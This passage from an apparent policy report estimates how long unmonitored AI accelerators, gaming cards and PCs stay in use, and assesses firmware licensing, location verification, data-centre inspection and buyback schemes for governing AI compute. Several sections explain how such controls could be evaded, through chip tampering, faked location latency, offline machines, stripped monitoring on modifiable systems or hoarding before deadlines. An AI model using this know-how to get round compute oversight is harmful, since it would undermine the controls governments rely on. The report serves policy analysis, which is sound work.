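| Consumer GPUs | 5 | 11.5 | 23 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
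| AI accelerators | 5.5 | 12.7 | 25 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary servers | 5.7 | 13.2 | 26 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| PCs and laptops | 6 | 13.8 | 28 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

Times are in years from the day every new machine has the feature. The ageing columns count all existing accelerators as new because most are less than two years old. This is why accelerators take longer than PCs to fall to 10% under ageing, despite their shorter average life.

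Both models probably underestimate how long the last few percent of old machines will take to disappear. Suppose 5% of machines end up in cupboards, or with people who look after them, and last 20 years on average with a constant retirement rate. Even if every other machine vanished at once, the total would take 32 years to fall to 1% of the original number. The phone figures in the table have the same weakness, because they cover only phones in use and leave out the billions that may be lying in drawers.

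An incomplete mandate also limits how far the uncovered share can fall. If 3% of new graphics cards lack the feature, because a factory ignores the rule or a workshop removes the feature, the uncovered share can never fall below about 3%. For accelerators, the minimum could be much higher unless China applied the same requirement to its own chips.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

The models estimate how many old machines still work, whereas Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long it takes for old accelerators to become too small a share of the total to matter at the frontier. When the total grows quickly, that share can fall sharply while most of the old chips are still running.

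Suppose world accelerator capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and old chips retire at a constant rate with an average life of six years. Chips sold before the mandate would make up 10% of world capacity after about two years, when 70% of them would still work, and 1% after a little over four years, when about half would still work. If the starting stock were 40 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 20 million would be enough for around 6,000 simultaneous year-long runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

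Aarne and Petrie would worry less about the surviving unmonitored chips, because they expect whoever has the newest hardware to use that lead to build defences. On their view, the right measure is these chips' share of the total. But the number of surviving chips matters more for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability.

By the same arithmetic, 1% of the roughly 3 million fast gaming cards, or 30,000, would remain after 10 to 23 years. If all of them were among the very fastest, a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about a third of them. But a buyer would have to collect that third from thousands of owners, which would be slow and hard to keep quiet. Turnover is therefore a fairly good defence against pooled use of consumer cards, if there is time for it.

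Replacement offers almost no protection against a person who needs only one machine. Going from 300 million cards to one would take about 24 years if cards go out of use faster as they age, and nearly a century if they do so at a constant rate. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the last few cards behave like the average. But they show that waiting can't bring coverage close enough to 100% to prevent misuse on one machine.

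### Two earlier mandates

Windows 11 is a close precedent for replacing old machines with monitored ones. Released in October 2021, it requires a security chip called a TPM 2.0 and a fairly recent processor. Many owners already had the chip, because Microsoft had required manufacturers to include it in most new Windows PCs since July 2016. The processor rule excluded more machines, because suitable processors didn't reach most new PCs until around the middle of 2018.

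In November 2025 Jeff Clarke, then Dell's chief operating officer, told investors that the world had about 1.5 billion PCs. He said about 500 million of them could not run Windows 11, and another 500 million could but were still on older software. Two months later Microsoft announced that Windows 11 had a billion users. Adding those to Clarke's two groups gives a total closer to 2 billion PCs, so the machines that could not run Windows 11 made up between a quarter and a third of all PCs. All of these figures are rounded and come from companies with a commercial interest in selling PCs or software.

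About 7.4 years had passed since suitable processors became standard. With a six-year average life, the constant-rate model predicts that 29% of the old machines would remain, and the ageing model predicts 12%. The constant-rate model clearly fits the observed share better. The ageing model could match it only if PCs lasted eight to ten years on average, which is possible but would make the six-year figure wrong. Either way, planners should expect old PCs to stay in use longer than the optimistic columns show.

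The 500 million capable machines still on older software are just as important. Their owners had the necessary hardware but had not switched to the system that relied on it. Microsoft gave them a strong reason to switch when it ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but it also offered consumers another year of security updates. A government that wanted monitoring on old PCs would face the same pressure to make exceptions, and a user with something to hide would not want to upgrade.

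American rules on locating emergency callers set a firmer deadline. In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began requiring mobile networks to tell emergency operators where a caller was. A network could calculate the caller's position from its masts or sell phones that found their own position, usually by satellite. For networks that chose the second method, the general timetable required every new digital handset to have the feature by the end of 2002, and 95% of subscribers' handsets to have it by the end of 2005.

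If Americans then kept a phone for two years on average, 22% of the old handsets would remain after three years under the constant-rate model and 6% under the ageing model. The number of subscribers grew by almost half over the same period, so the old handsets' share would fall to about 15% or 4% respectively. The target was therefore achievable under the ageing model but not under the constant-rate model. Several networks missed it, including Sprint Nextel, Alltel and US Cellular, and the FCC took action against those three in 2007.

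The phone companies had advantages that no government would have with graphics cards. They decided which handsets could join the network, knew every subscriber and could offer a cheap new phone to anyone with an old one. A handset that lost its connection was also nearly useless. A gaming card can run a model offline without anyone's permission, so a regulator could copy the FCC's sales timetable but could not cut off the last old devices as the networks could. Phones are the only class of consumer machine that can still be cut off this way, and even a disconnected phone can still compute.

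### Resale, hoarding and expensive memory

People often quote how long the first owner keeps a device, which is shorter than the device's working life. When an owner trades in a phone after three years, somebody else may use it for another three, perhaps in another country, so resale doesn't reduce the number of working machines.

For accelerators, this could make quick replacement a problem. When a cloud company decides that its four-year-old chips are no longer worth the electricity, a smaller firm may buy them. The faster large companies renew their data centres, the more old accelerators reach unmonitored buyers. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed FlexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Applying the same rule to retired older chips would keep them off the second-hand market, though owners would lose the resale value.

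A deadline announced in advance gives buyers time to stock up. If they buy one extra year's worth of unmonitored machines before the deadline, and the average life is six years, the old stock starts out 17% larger. At a constant retirement rate, it then takes about 11 months longer to fall to any given size. Buying three extra years' worth makes the delay about two and a half years. Machines kept sealed in a warehouse would lengthen the delay further, because they don't wear out through use.

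The lead times for new designs make hoarding easy, because a manufacturer that needs up to four years to add a supervisor processor can't keep its plans secret from customers for that long. A government could limit the rush to buy by capping sales of unmonitored machines from the day of the announcement. Plan A's permits would be more useful for this than for responding to doubled production. The government could also record bulk purchases during the transition, so that it at least knew who had bought the last unmonitored machines.

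Owners also keep machines longer when new ones cost more. Memory became much more expensive in late 2025 and 2026, as manufacturers shifted factory capacity to the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that higher memory prices would cut PC shipments by about 10% that year and phone shipments by about 8%, and that consumers would keep their PCs about 20% longer. If that increase became permanent, the average PC lifespan would rise from 6 years to 7.2. The time until only 10% of the old PCs remained would grow from 13.8 years to 16.6 if PCs are retired at a constant rate, or from 7.9 to 9.4 if retirement becomes more likely as they age.

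A short price spike would do less harm, because many owners would only postpone a purchase by a year or two. But a mandate that began during a shortage would take effect slowly, and any feature that raised the price of new machines would slow it further. A subsidy for monitored machines could offset this if it at least matched the price increase and required buyers to give up a working old machine.

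## Adding monitoring to machines already sold

Unmonitored machines would take a decade or more to wear out. A government that couldn't wait that long could retrofit them by adding governance features to the devices or their surroundings. AI accelerators are the best place to start, because five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute and many of their chips already contain the security hardware that an update would rely on.

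### Licences delivered by firmware

Every AI chip runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designs a firmware update that would stop a chip from working without a current licence from a regulator. Researchers call this offline licensing. It would work as follows:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number. If the regulator approves, it returns a small file signed with its secret key. The file names the chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run.
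2. When the chip starts, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and lets the chip work normally.
4. The firmware counts down the clock cycles. At zero the chip halts until the owner supplies another licence.

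Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs about 1.7 billion a second, so the licence would last about a week. The owner could request licences by email, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection. To shut a chip down, the regulator would refuse to renew its licence, though the chip would run until its current one expired. An owner who had saved up licences could continue for longer, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that old licences are used up before issuing more.

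The chip needs secure boot, so that it runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. It needs rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version without the licence check. It also needs memory that the owner can't easily alter, to record which licences it has used. Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 has all of these, but Petrie found no figure for how much protected memory is free. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, each of which it can set once. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could take weekly licences for just under two years, or monthly ones for about eight. Longer licences would save memory but make it slower to stop a chip in an emergency.

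Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case the update could reach new and existing chips within a year. These estimates are rough because chipmakers don't publish the details that determine how hard the work is. Company policy could be a bigger obstacle. A licence check would be a kill switch, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its GPUs don't have kill switches.

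Owners would also have to install the update. Governments could require this by law or as a condition of keeping easy approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would probably comply, but someone with smuggled chips would not, and their old firmware would keep working. Rollback protection only prevents an owner from removing the licence check after installing it. Licensing would therefore give a regulator control over chips whose owners cooperate, but would help little with hidden ones.

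Google and Amazon design many of the chips they use. If the same company owns the chips and signs their firmware, a regulator has to trust it to include a genuine licence check. Adding the check to Huawei's chips would require China's cooperation. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would also protect against the theft of one regulator's key. Under an agreement between the United States and China, though, requiring both signatures would let either government shut down the other's data centres by withholding its own, and neither seems likely to accept that for chips it already owns.

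Determined owners could defeat the check by physically tampering with the chip. Petrie thinks this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Licensing therefore protects better against a large secret training run than against a group that needs only a few accelerators. The licence doesn't restrict what an approved owner computes. A regulator would know who was using a chip and for roughly how long, but would need another method to find out whether the chip was training a dangerous model.

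### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers a retrofit called Fleet Intelligence that reports where chips are. The customer installs a small program on the computers that hold the GPUs. Nvidia says the program collects data on temperature, power use, faults and workload but can't change how the GPU runs. On newer chips it also collects a description of the firmware, signed with the GPU's own key. Nvidia's servers compare this description with the expected values once a day, or on demand, and report whether the chip is genuine and unaltered. The software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

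The software supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it provides signed proof only for the two later ones. H100s can produce such proof for other purposes, so Nvidia might be able to extend the service to them. For now, an H100's location report is easier to fake because nothing ties it securely to a particular chip.

About half of the world's accelerator capacity may already be able to provide signed proof. Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 chips supplied about 8.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips made up half of the roughly 20 million added since then, they now supply 18 to 19 million of about 40 million H100-equivalents. Far fewer chips are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia said on 30 November covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about 0.4% of the 23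 million accelerators estimated earlier.

That number should rise under Nvidia's new requirement for foreign companies that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds. The requirement is a change of position for Nvidia, which had opposed tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

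The location estimate is also coarse. Voltgrid News cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method estimates distance from a signal's round-trip time, and ordinary network equipment can easily add a fifth of a millisecond, which could make a chip seem 30 kilometres further away. The estimate can still show which country most chips are in, but not who is renting them, and a well-resourced owner might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

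The software would probably be most useful for showing which chips fail to report. If a company bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,200 reported, officials could ask about the other 800 and demand to see them. They would need Nvidia's sales records as well as the location data, and they would need to follow up quickly, since some chips will fail to report only because they are broken or still in boxes.

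A stricter version could combine location checks with licensing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that shuts down or limits chips when they move to an unauthorised area. It presents this as a way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. That standard is sensible for smuggling, where each chip recovered reduces the buyer's computing power, but it would be too low for preventing misuse that needs only one machine.

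### Monitoring the data centre

Inspectors could also leave the chips alone and monitor what goes into and out of the building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI, 2026) describes such a design for rival states that don't trust each other's chips, and assumes that each has hackers as good as any in the world. The inspecting country wants to know whether the chips are being used as agreed, while the country being inspected wants to protect its trade secrets and its users' data.

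The system records everything but examines only a random sample. Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre:

1. The question arrives through an optical fibre. A glass splitter copies the light to a simple device called a network tap, which also receives a copy of the answer.
2. The tap converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes, but doesn't reveal the data. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.
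3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to an isolated computer room in the same facility.
4. Each side has its own computer in that room. Both check the data against the hashes, run the same model on the same question and see whether they get the same answer. They then check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
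5. If the two computers agree, the inspectors receive the result and nothing else.

An operator who can't produce the data, or produces data that doesn't match its hash, fails the check. A different answer in step 4 could mean cheating or a technical fault. Parallel chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the result, so the operator has to record extra details or use software that fixes the order. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but the checks wouldn't deter cheating if the parties excused every mismatch as a fault.

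Random checks work well because large violations involve so many operations. If inspectors checked one request in a million, a secret project that needed 10 million disguised requests would almost certainly fail at least one check. With 100,000 disguised requests, the chance of catching it would be about 10%. A state that wants to stay in an agreement must avoid failing even one check, so Cankaya argues that such a state is much cheaper to guard against than an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered.

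The checks depend on a complete record, so guards and equipment have to prevent data from bypassing the taps. Inspectors would continuously watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors would look for suspicious radio or sound signals, and staff would examine a random sample of the cables, splitters and seals. Cankaya doesn't rely on seals alone, because a capable state might open them without leaving a trace. Standards exist for building a secure room, but people have less experience adding such protection to large numbers of existing data centres.

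A simpler physical measure would limit how fast racks of chips can exchange data. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send a full set of one-byte updates for a model with a trillion weights, while ordinary chatbot text would pass easily. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut this to 17 minutes, so the limit would slow training without preventing it. It would work better alongside the random checks.

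These methods are attractive for existing hardware because they require no new chips. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these goals, and allowing a year or two for building, testing and negotiation would be more realistic. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

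The cost goal is also easier to meet at large sites. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so a 1% budget is $31 million for guards and equipment. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. Even a 10% budget would then be $50,000, roughly one guard's annual pay, but guarding a room around the clock takes at least four people. Small clusters would need to share a site, which is one reason proposals such as the MIRI draft agreement would move them into larger facilities.

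### What an update can reach on phones and PCs

Because nobody could put guards and network taps in a billion homes, monitoring consumer devices would have to rely on updates from the companies that supply their software. Microsoft, Apple and Google can update operating systems, and graphics-card makers can update drivers, the programs through which the operating system uses the card. Apple and Google can also refuse to offer an app in their stores.

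An operating system could record how long a graphics chip runs at full load and which program is using it. The chip's driver could record more, because every calculation sent to the chip passes through it. An app store could reject apps that run unapproved AI models. This would be fairly effective on iPhones and consoles, whose owners mostly get software from one store, but much less effective on PCs, where people can install programs from almost anywhere.

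A Windows 11 update would miss many machines. Windows 11 has about a billion users, and estimates of the total number of PCs range from 1.5 to 2 billion, so the update would reach roughly half to two thirds of them. If gaming PCs have a similar share, at least 100 million of the 300 million gaming cards would remain unmonitored. By the earlier pooled-training formula, covering two thirds of the available machines makes a run take three times as long. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, the run would be back to its original length in about seven months.

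Attestation could show which machines had installed the update, since it lets a remote server compare the software a PC loaded at startup with the approved versions. It gives much less evidence of what the PC runs after startup, because an approved web browser or programming tool can run unapproved code. A clean result from one PC also gives no information about any other PC.

A failed or missing attestation matters only if the owner needs something from the party that asks for it. A bank can turn away a phone that fails the check, and a game company can keep a modified console off its network. Someone running a downloaded model at home doesn't need any such service to run it. The machine can stay offline, so it receives no updates and sends no reports. Its owner can also install an operating system without the monitoring, since several of the main ones are free to copy and modify, including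 Linux, which is already used for much AI work.

Updates could do more for owners whose machines have been hijacked. If a criminal trained a model on a few million of these PCs, their owners would want to stop it. The operating system could warn them that a program had kept the graphics card and network busy for days, and offer to block it. The warning wouldn't need to leave the machine, so this would protect against one form of pooled training with little loss of privacy.

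### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one kind of computation on gaming cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February with software that looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test version of its driver that removed the limit on some machines.

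In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to other models, but only to newly made cards, so cards already sold kept their full mining speed. Developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed on the limited cards within months and all of it by May 2022. The limiter is therefore not an example of a successful retrofit, and even on new cards it gave only temporary protection.

Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler than the mining limiter, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. That advantage would disappear on home computers, where a government would want to limit AI without slowing games. Ethereum mining also used one known method, which Nvidia's engineers could study. AI models use the same kinds of calculation as the software that sharpens images in games, and their methods change every few months. A limit on AI would probably slow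 more unrelated programs than the mining limiter did, and be harder to maintain.

Cutting the speed of cards already sold would also take away performance their owners had paid for. Nvidia avoided a dispute over this in 2021. A government that ordered such an update could expect lawsuits and demands for compensation, and many owners would refuse to install it.

### California's age-signal law

California is about to require changes to devices already in use. Starting on 1 January 2027, its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, will require operating systems with an account-setup feature to send apps the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The person setting up the account will have to state the age or birth date of the device's main user.

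If a device's owner finished account setup before that date, the operating system's maker has until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age. The deadline is in the text the governor signed on 10 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). The law will therefore reach existing devices within six months of taking effect, and within two years of the original act's passage. Waiting for all the old phones and PCs to wear out would take several times as long.

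The law was easier to extend to old devices because it requires so little. Users must state an age when they set up a new account, but on older devices the company only has to give them the option. They don't have to prove their age in either case. The law also protects companies from liability for wrong age signals if they make a good-faith effort, taking technical limitations into account, so it probably wouldn't punish a company that could no longer update a ten-year-old phone. An AI monitoring rule would require users to accept a much greater intrusion, and it would fail if they could decline.

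California also excluded operating systems that anyone may copy, redistribute and modify. Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had raised concerns about how the original act would apply to them. CyberInsider reports that the amending bill with this exclusion passed the state Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0. The exclusion makes sense in a law about children's phones, because few children set up their own Linux machines. In an AI law, a similar exclusion would exempt the systems used for much serious AI work. Leaving it out wouldn't solve the problem either, since anyone with the right to modify the software could remove the monitoring and share the result.

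### Whether monitoring can spare ordinary users

Critics of monitoring home computers object that no known method can detect dangerous computation while keeping everything else private. A graphics card multiplies tables of numbers whether it is improving the picture in a game, helping a student analyse proteins or helping someone design a pathogen. To tell these apart, a monitor would probably have to examine the program, the model or the user's questions, which would also reveal people's medical worries, political opinions and unpublished work.

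Even a monitor that rarely made mistakes would raise far too many false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flagged one gaming PC in 10,000 each year and caught every dangerous user. With 300 million machines and 100 dangerous users, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms and 100 correct ones. Investigators would search the computers of about 300 innocent people for each dangerous user they found. The number of dangerous users is invented, but the problem remains unless such users are much more common than assumed here or the monitor is much more accurate.

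Overseers can measure how much computing a machine does without reading the owner's data, as Petrie's licences do by counting clock cycles. This works in a data centre, where a very large amount of computing is suspicious in itself. At home, a keen gamer may use as many cycles as someone running a dangerous model, so a threshold low enough to catch the model would restrict gamers too.

Cankaya's system protects private data better, because inspectors see only hashes and the final result. It still needs an isolated room, two trusted computers and guards to make sure no data bypasses the taps. A home user would have to hand over the private data behind any hash the inspectors chose, and nobody could be sure that the machine had recorded everything. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a computer prove that it ran an approved calculation without revealing the data, might one day remove part of this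 difficulty. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they mature, and they would prove nothing about work the owner never reported.

A third approach would have the device look only for known dangerous models. It could compare files against a list of fingerprints and send nothing to the authorities unless there was a match. But somebody would first have to identify each model and add it to the list, and small changes to a model would give it a different fingerprint. A looser comparison would catch more altered copies and also flag more harmless models. Users would have to trust whoever maintained the list, because the same tool could search for banned books or leaked documents.

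The history of California's law gives some support to fears that monitoring would spread. In May 2026 EFF, which had objected on behalf of Linux users, warned that the draft amendments would make every browser and website collect users' ages. The final text applies to downloadable apps, and bars operating-system providers and app developers from sharing the age signal with third parties for purposes the law doesn't require. This suggests that lawmakers can limit such a system but may also try to widen it within a year of creating it.

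It is doubtful that monitoring home computers would prevent a catastrophe, and people who would accept a large loss of privacy for that purpose would need to show that it does. A person planning serious harm could use an offline machine or remove the monitoring, while hundreds of millions of ordinary users left it in place. Heim and colleagues' advice to exclude small-scale computing therefore seems right for general monitoring of what people run at home. Local warnings about hijacked machines are a reasonable exception, because they help the owner and need no central record.

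### What a retrofit could achieve for each class

The table gives rough estimates for a government that started now. The share for the five largest accelerator owners comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, and the PC figures come from the number of Windows 11 users. The other shares are judgements based on how closely each supplier controls its devices. "Reachable" means somebody could deliver the measure to a machine, which is easier than keeping it in place.

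| Device class | Reachable share | Time needed | Assurance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators held by the five largest owners | Nearly all, or about 70% of world accelerator capacity | About 1 year for licences at best; 1–2 years for network taps and inspectors | High against large secret training runs, if inspectors control the site |
| AI accelerators held by other known owners | Most, but few small sites could afford full inspection | 1–2 years | Moderate: shows the country, and which chips have stopped reporting |
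| Hidden or smuggled accelerators | Almost none | – | None until someone finds them |
| Ordinary servers | Most, through the firms that run them | 1–2 years | Low, because those firms control the software |
| Consumer GPUs | Half to two thirds | About 2 years | Low against deliberate misuse; useful against hijacking |
| PCs and laptops | Half to two thirds | About 2 years | Low against deliberate misuse; useful against hijacking |
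| Smartphones | About three quarters | 1–2 years | Moderate: good evidence of approved system software, little about what apps compute |
| Game consoles | Nearly all that go online | Under 1 year | High while the console is online and unmodified |

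## Buying back, recalling or confiscating machines

An owner can decline a software update, and a machine that stays offline never receives one. To deal with such machines, a government would have to either persuade their owners to give them up or confiscate them.

The gentlest option is a voluntary buyback, in which the government offers owners money for their machines. A paid recall adds a deadline, after which keeping the machine is illegal or the manufacturer disables it. Under compulsory consolidation, owners keep the title to their machines but must house them at a monitored site. The harshest option is seizure, in which police take machines from owners who have ignored the rules, and courts fine or imprison those owners. More forceful options require more information about owners and their machines. A buyback requires little more than a budget and some advertising, but police can't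 seize a machine without knowing who has it and where it is.

### How the MIRI draft would gather accelerators

The MIRI draft agreement relies mainly on consolidation. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to report it to their government. Each government would send the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network links, and would update it every 90 days. Owners could not split a cluster to get below the threshold. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrapped and repair it later.

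Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, most chips would stay where they are. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would keep operating under their present owners once inspectors had added monitoring and security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments could also buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips early.

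Leaving machines with their owners avoids a large expense. Buying the world's 40 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.2 trillion at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, though newer chips cost less for the same speed. Buying only the smallest covered clusters is more realistic. The earlier estimates imply about 43,000 sites with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. If they average 40 each, a government fund could buy all of this hardware for about $54 billion.

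The draft's articles set one deadline for every cluster, but an appendix gives a slower schedule for registering them. Officials would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years. On the earlier estimates, that means about 670 sites on the first day, 17,000 by day 100 and 60,000 by the end. For small clusters, two years is more believable than 120 days, and some would also have to wait for space in a larger data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged schedule gives states more chances to hide chips.

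The early stages look feasible because five companies own most of the hardware, and each knows where its racks are. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census based on chipmakers' records could reach very high coverage fairly easily, partly because export controls already require companies to keep such records. They don't expect it to be perfect, because a government could press companies to falsify records.

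*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, is more optimistic. It argues that states could probably find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. That condition no longer holds. By the earlier calculation, about 3,200 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Officials would therefore have to finish the first two stages of the schedule to cover everyone able to train a strong model.

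### The same procedure for gaming cards

Collecting 300 million gaming cards in 120 days would require taking in 2.5 million a day. Officials would have no list of owners, because almost nobody records who owns a card after the first sale. They would have to ask the public to come forward and estimate how many people hadn't done so.

Moving home users' graphics cards to monitored sites would make little sense. Owners could in principle play remotely, since companies already stream games from data centres, but building new servers for this would be cheaper than installing hundreds of millions of assorted old cards. Many of the graphics chips are built into laptops, so collecting them would mean taking the whole computer and the owner's files. For home users, moving the cards would amount to a buyback or a recall, because they would not get a usable machine back.

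The MIRI draft doesn't attempt this. Its schedule lists "Never" as the date for registering a single H100, and a typical gaming card is about a twentieth as fast as an H100.

### How many owners complied in earlier schemes

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996, Australia banned self-loading rifles and several kinds of shotgun, and paid owners to hand them in over the following year. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun.

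Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was. The Australian Crime Commission told the Senate that no reliable count exists, because three states had not required owners to register many types of rifle and shotgun. Fox News' *Australian amnesty nets 57000 firearms and rocket launcher* reports that the ban and buyback together cut the number of guns in civilian hands by almost a third. But some owners kept their banned guns. An amnesty two decades later brought in almost 2,500 guns of the types banned from 1996, although owners risked up to 14 years in prison for keeping an unregistered gun (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2018).

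The Australian case shows that a government can collect hundreds of thousands of items from private homes in a year if it combines payment with a ban, but it doesn't provide a compliance rate that would apply to computers. It also shows that the stock can grow back afterwards. According to the government's PM Transcripts archive, the prime minister said in December 2025 that Australia had more than 4 million guns, more than at the time of Port Arthur. Gamers would also buy replacements, probably faster ones, unless every new graphics card on sale had a governance feature.

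In 2019, after attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns and ran a buyback from July to December. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) reports that owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by February 2020. Police estimates of the number of banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so owners could have handed in or modified anywhere from a quarter of them to nearly all.

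Police had records of one category, military-style semi-automatics, whose owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences. The records listed 15,037 of these guns. By February 2020 owners had surrendered 67% of them, and another 28% were awaiting a decision, for instance on an application to keep the gun for pest control. That left 5% for police to follow up. This suggests that records make a large difference to compliance, although people who had accepted stricter licensing may also have been more willing to obey. Accelerators in large data centres resemble these recorded guns, unlike gaming cards, which are closer to the unrecorded ones.

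The Office of the Auditor-General says the range was also wide because owners could turn a legal gun into a banned one by adding a part such as a large magazine, which made the number of banned guns hard to estimate. A recall of graphics cards above a certain memory size would have the same problem, since workshops already fit larger memory chips to gaming cards.

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 is the closest case to computers and had the highest compliance. The phone went on sale in August 2016, and some of its batteries caught fire. Samsung offered refunds or exchanges, airlines banned the phone, and in December the company announced an update that would stop American phones from charging. By then, Samsung said, owners had returned more than 93% of the phones sold in the United States. By late January 2017 it had recovered about 96% of the 3.06 million sold worldwide. Most owners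 had acted before the American update, so it mainly put pressure on the last few percent.

Almost everything favoured Samsung's recall. The phones were only months old, mobile operators knew who had them, and the owners were in danger. Even so, about 120,000 phones remained outstanding. If the same share of gaming cards were not returned, 12 million would stay in circulation. Owners would also have less reason to return a gaming card, because one that might help a stranger build a weapon does not endanger them. They could also keep it offline to avoid an update.

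People's dependence on their devices also slowed the recall. Verizon, a large American network, at first refused to send out the update because it would leave some customers without a working phone over the holidays. A PC also holds its owner's work, and many households have only one. Most people could manage with a replacement, but they would need it before giving up their old machine.

Purely voluntary schemes collect less. Western Australia's ran from February 2024 to January 2026 and took in 83,764 guns, according to the Western Australian Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*. Gun ownership in the state fell by 24% in two years, but strict new gun laws also gave owners a reason to sell. A national buyback opened in New South Wales on 2 November 2026, after the 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach, and pays owners up to A$1,000 for each gun. Owners there surrendered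 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026).

### What a buyback of gaming cards would cost

The payments in a buyback are

cost = N × p × c

where N is the number of eligible cards, p the price paid for each and c the share that owners hand in.

To persuade owners who want to keep playing games, a voluntary scheme would need to pay close to the cost of a new card, or about $400 for a mid-range model. A compulsory scheme could pay the resale value, perhaps $200. The table assumes 25% compliance for voluntary schemes, rounded from Western Australia's result, and 60% for compulsory schemes, near the middle of New Zealand's range. The last two rows cover only the 3 million or so fastest cards, at assumed prices of $3,000 and $2,000.

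| Scheme | Eligible cards | Price | Handed in | Payments | Cards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, all cards | 300 million | $400 | 25% | $30 billion | 225 million |
| Compulsory, all cards | 300 million | $200 | 60% | $36 billion | 120 million |
| Voluntary, fastest cards | 3 million | $3,000 | 25% | $2.3 billion | 2.3 million |
| Compulsory, fastest cards | 3 million | $2,000 | 60% | $3.6 billion | 1.2 million |

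The compliance rate is the least reliable input to the cost estimate. The compulsory scheme for all cards would cost about $15 billion at one end of New Zealand's compliance range and about $60 billion at the other.

Administration would add to the cost. New Zealand's police first expected to spend NZ$18 million on administering their scheme, then raised the estimate to as much as NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 a gun. Australia spent about A$95 a gun. New Zealand held 605 collection events, and a typical one needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Graphics cards don't need armed guards, and owners could post them or take them to a shop, so $50 a card is a plausible guess. For 180 million cards, that would add another $9 billion.

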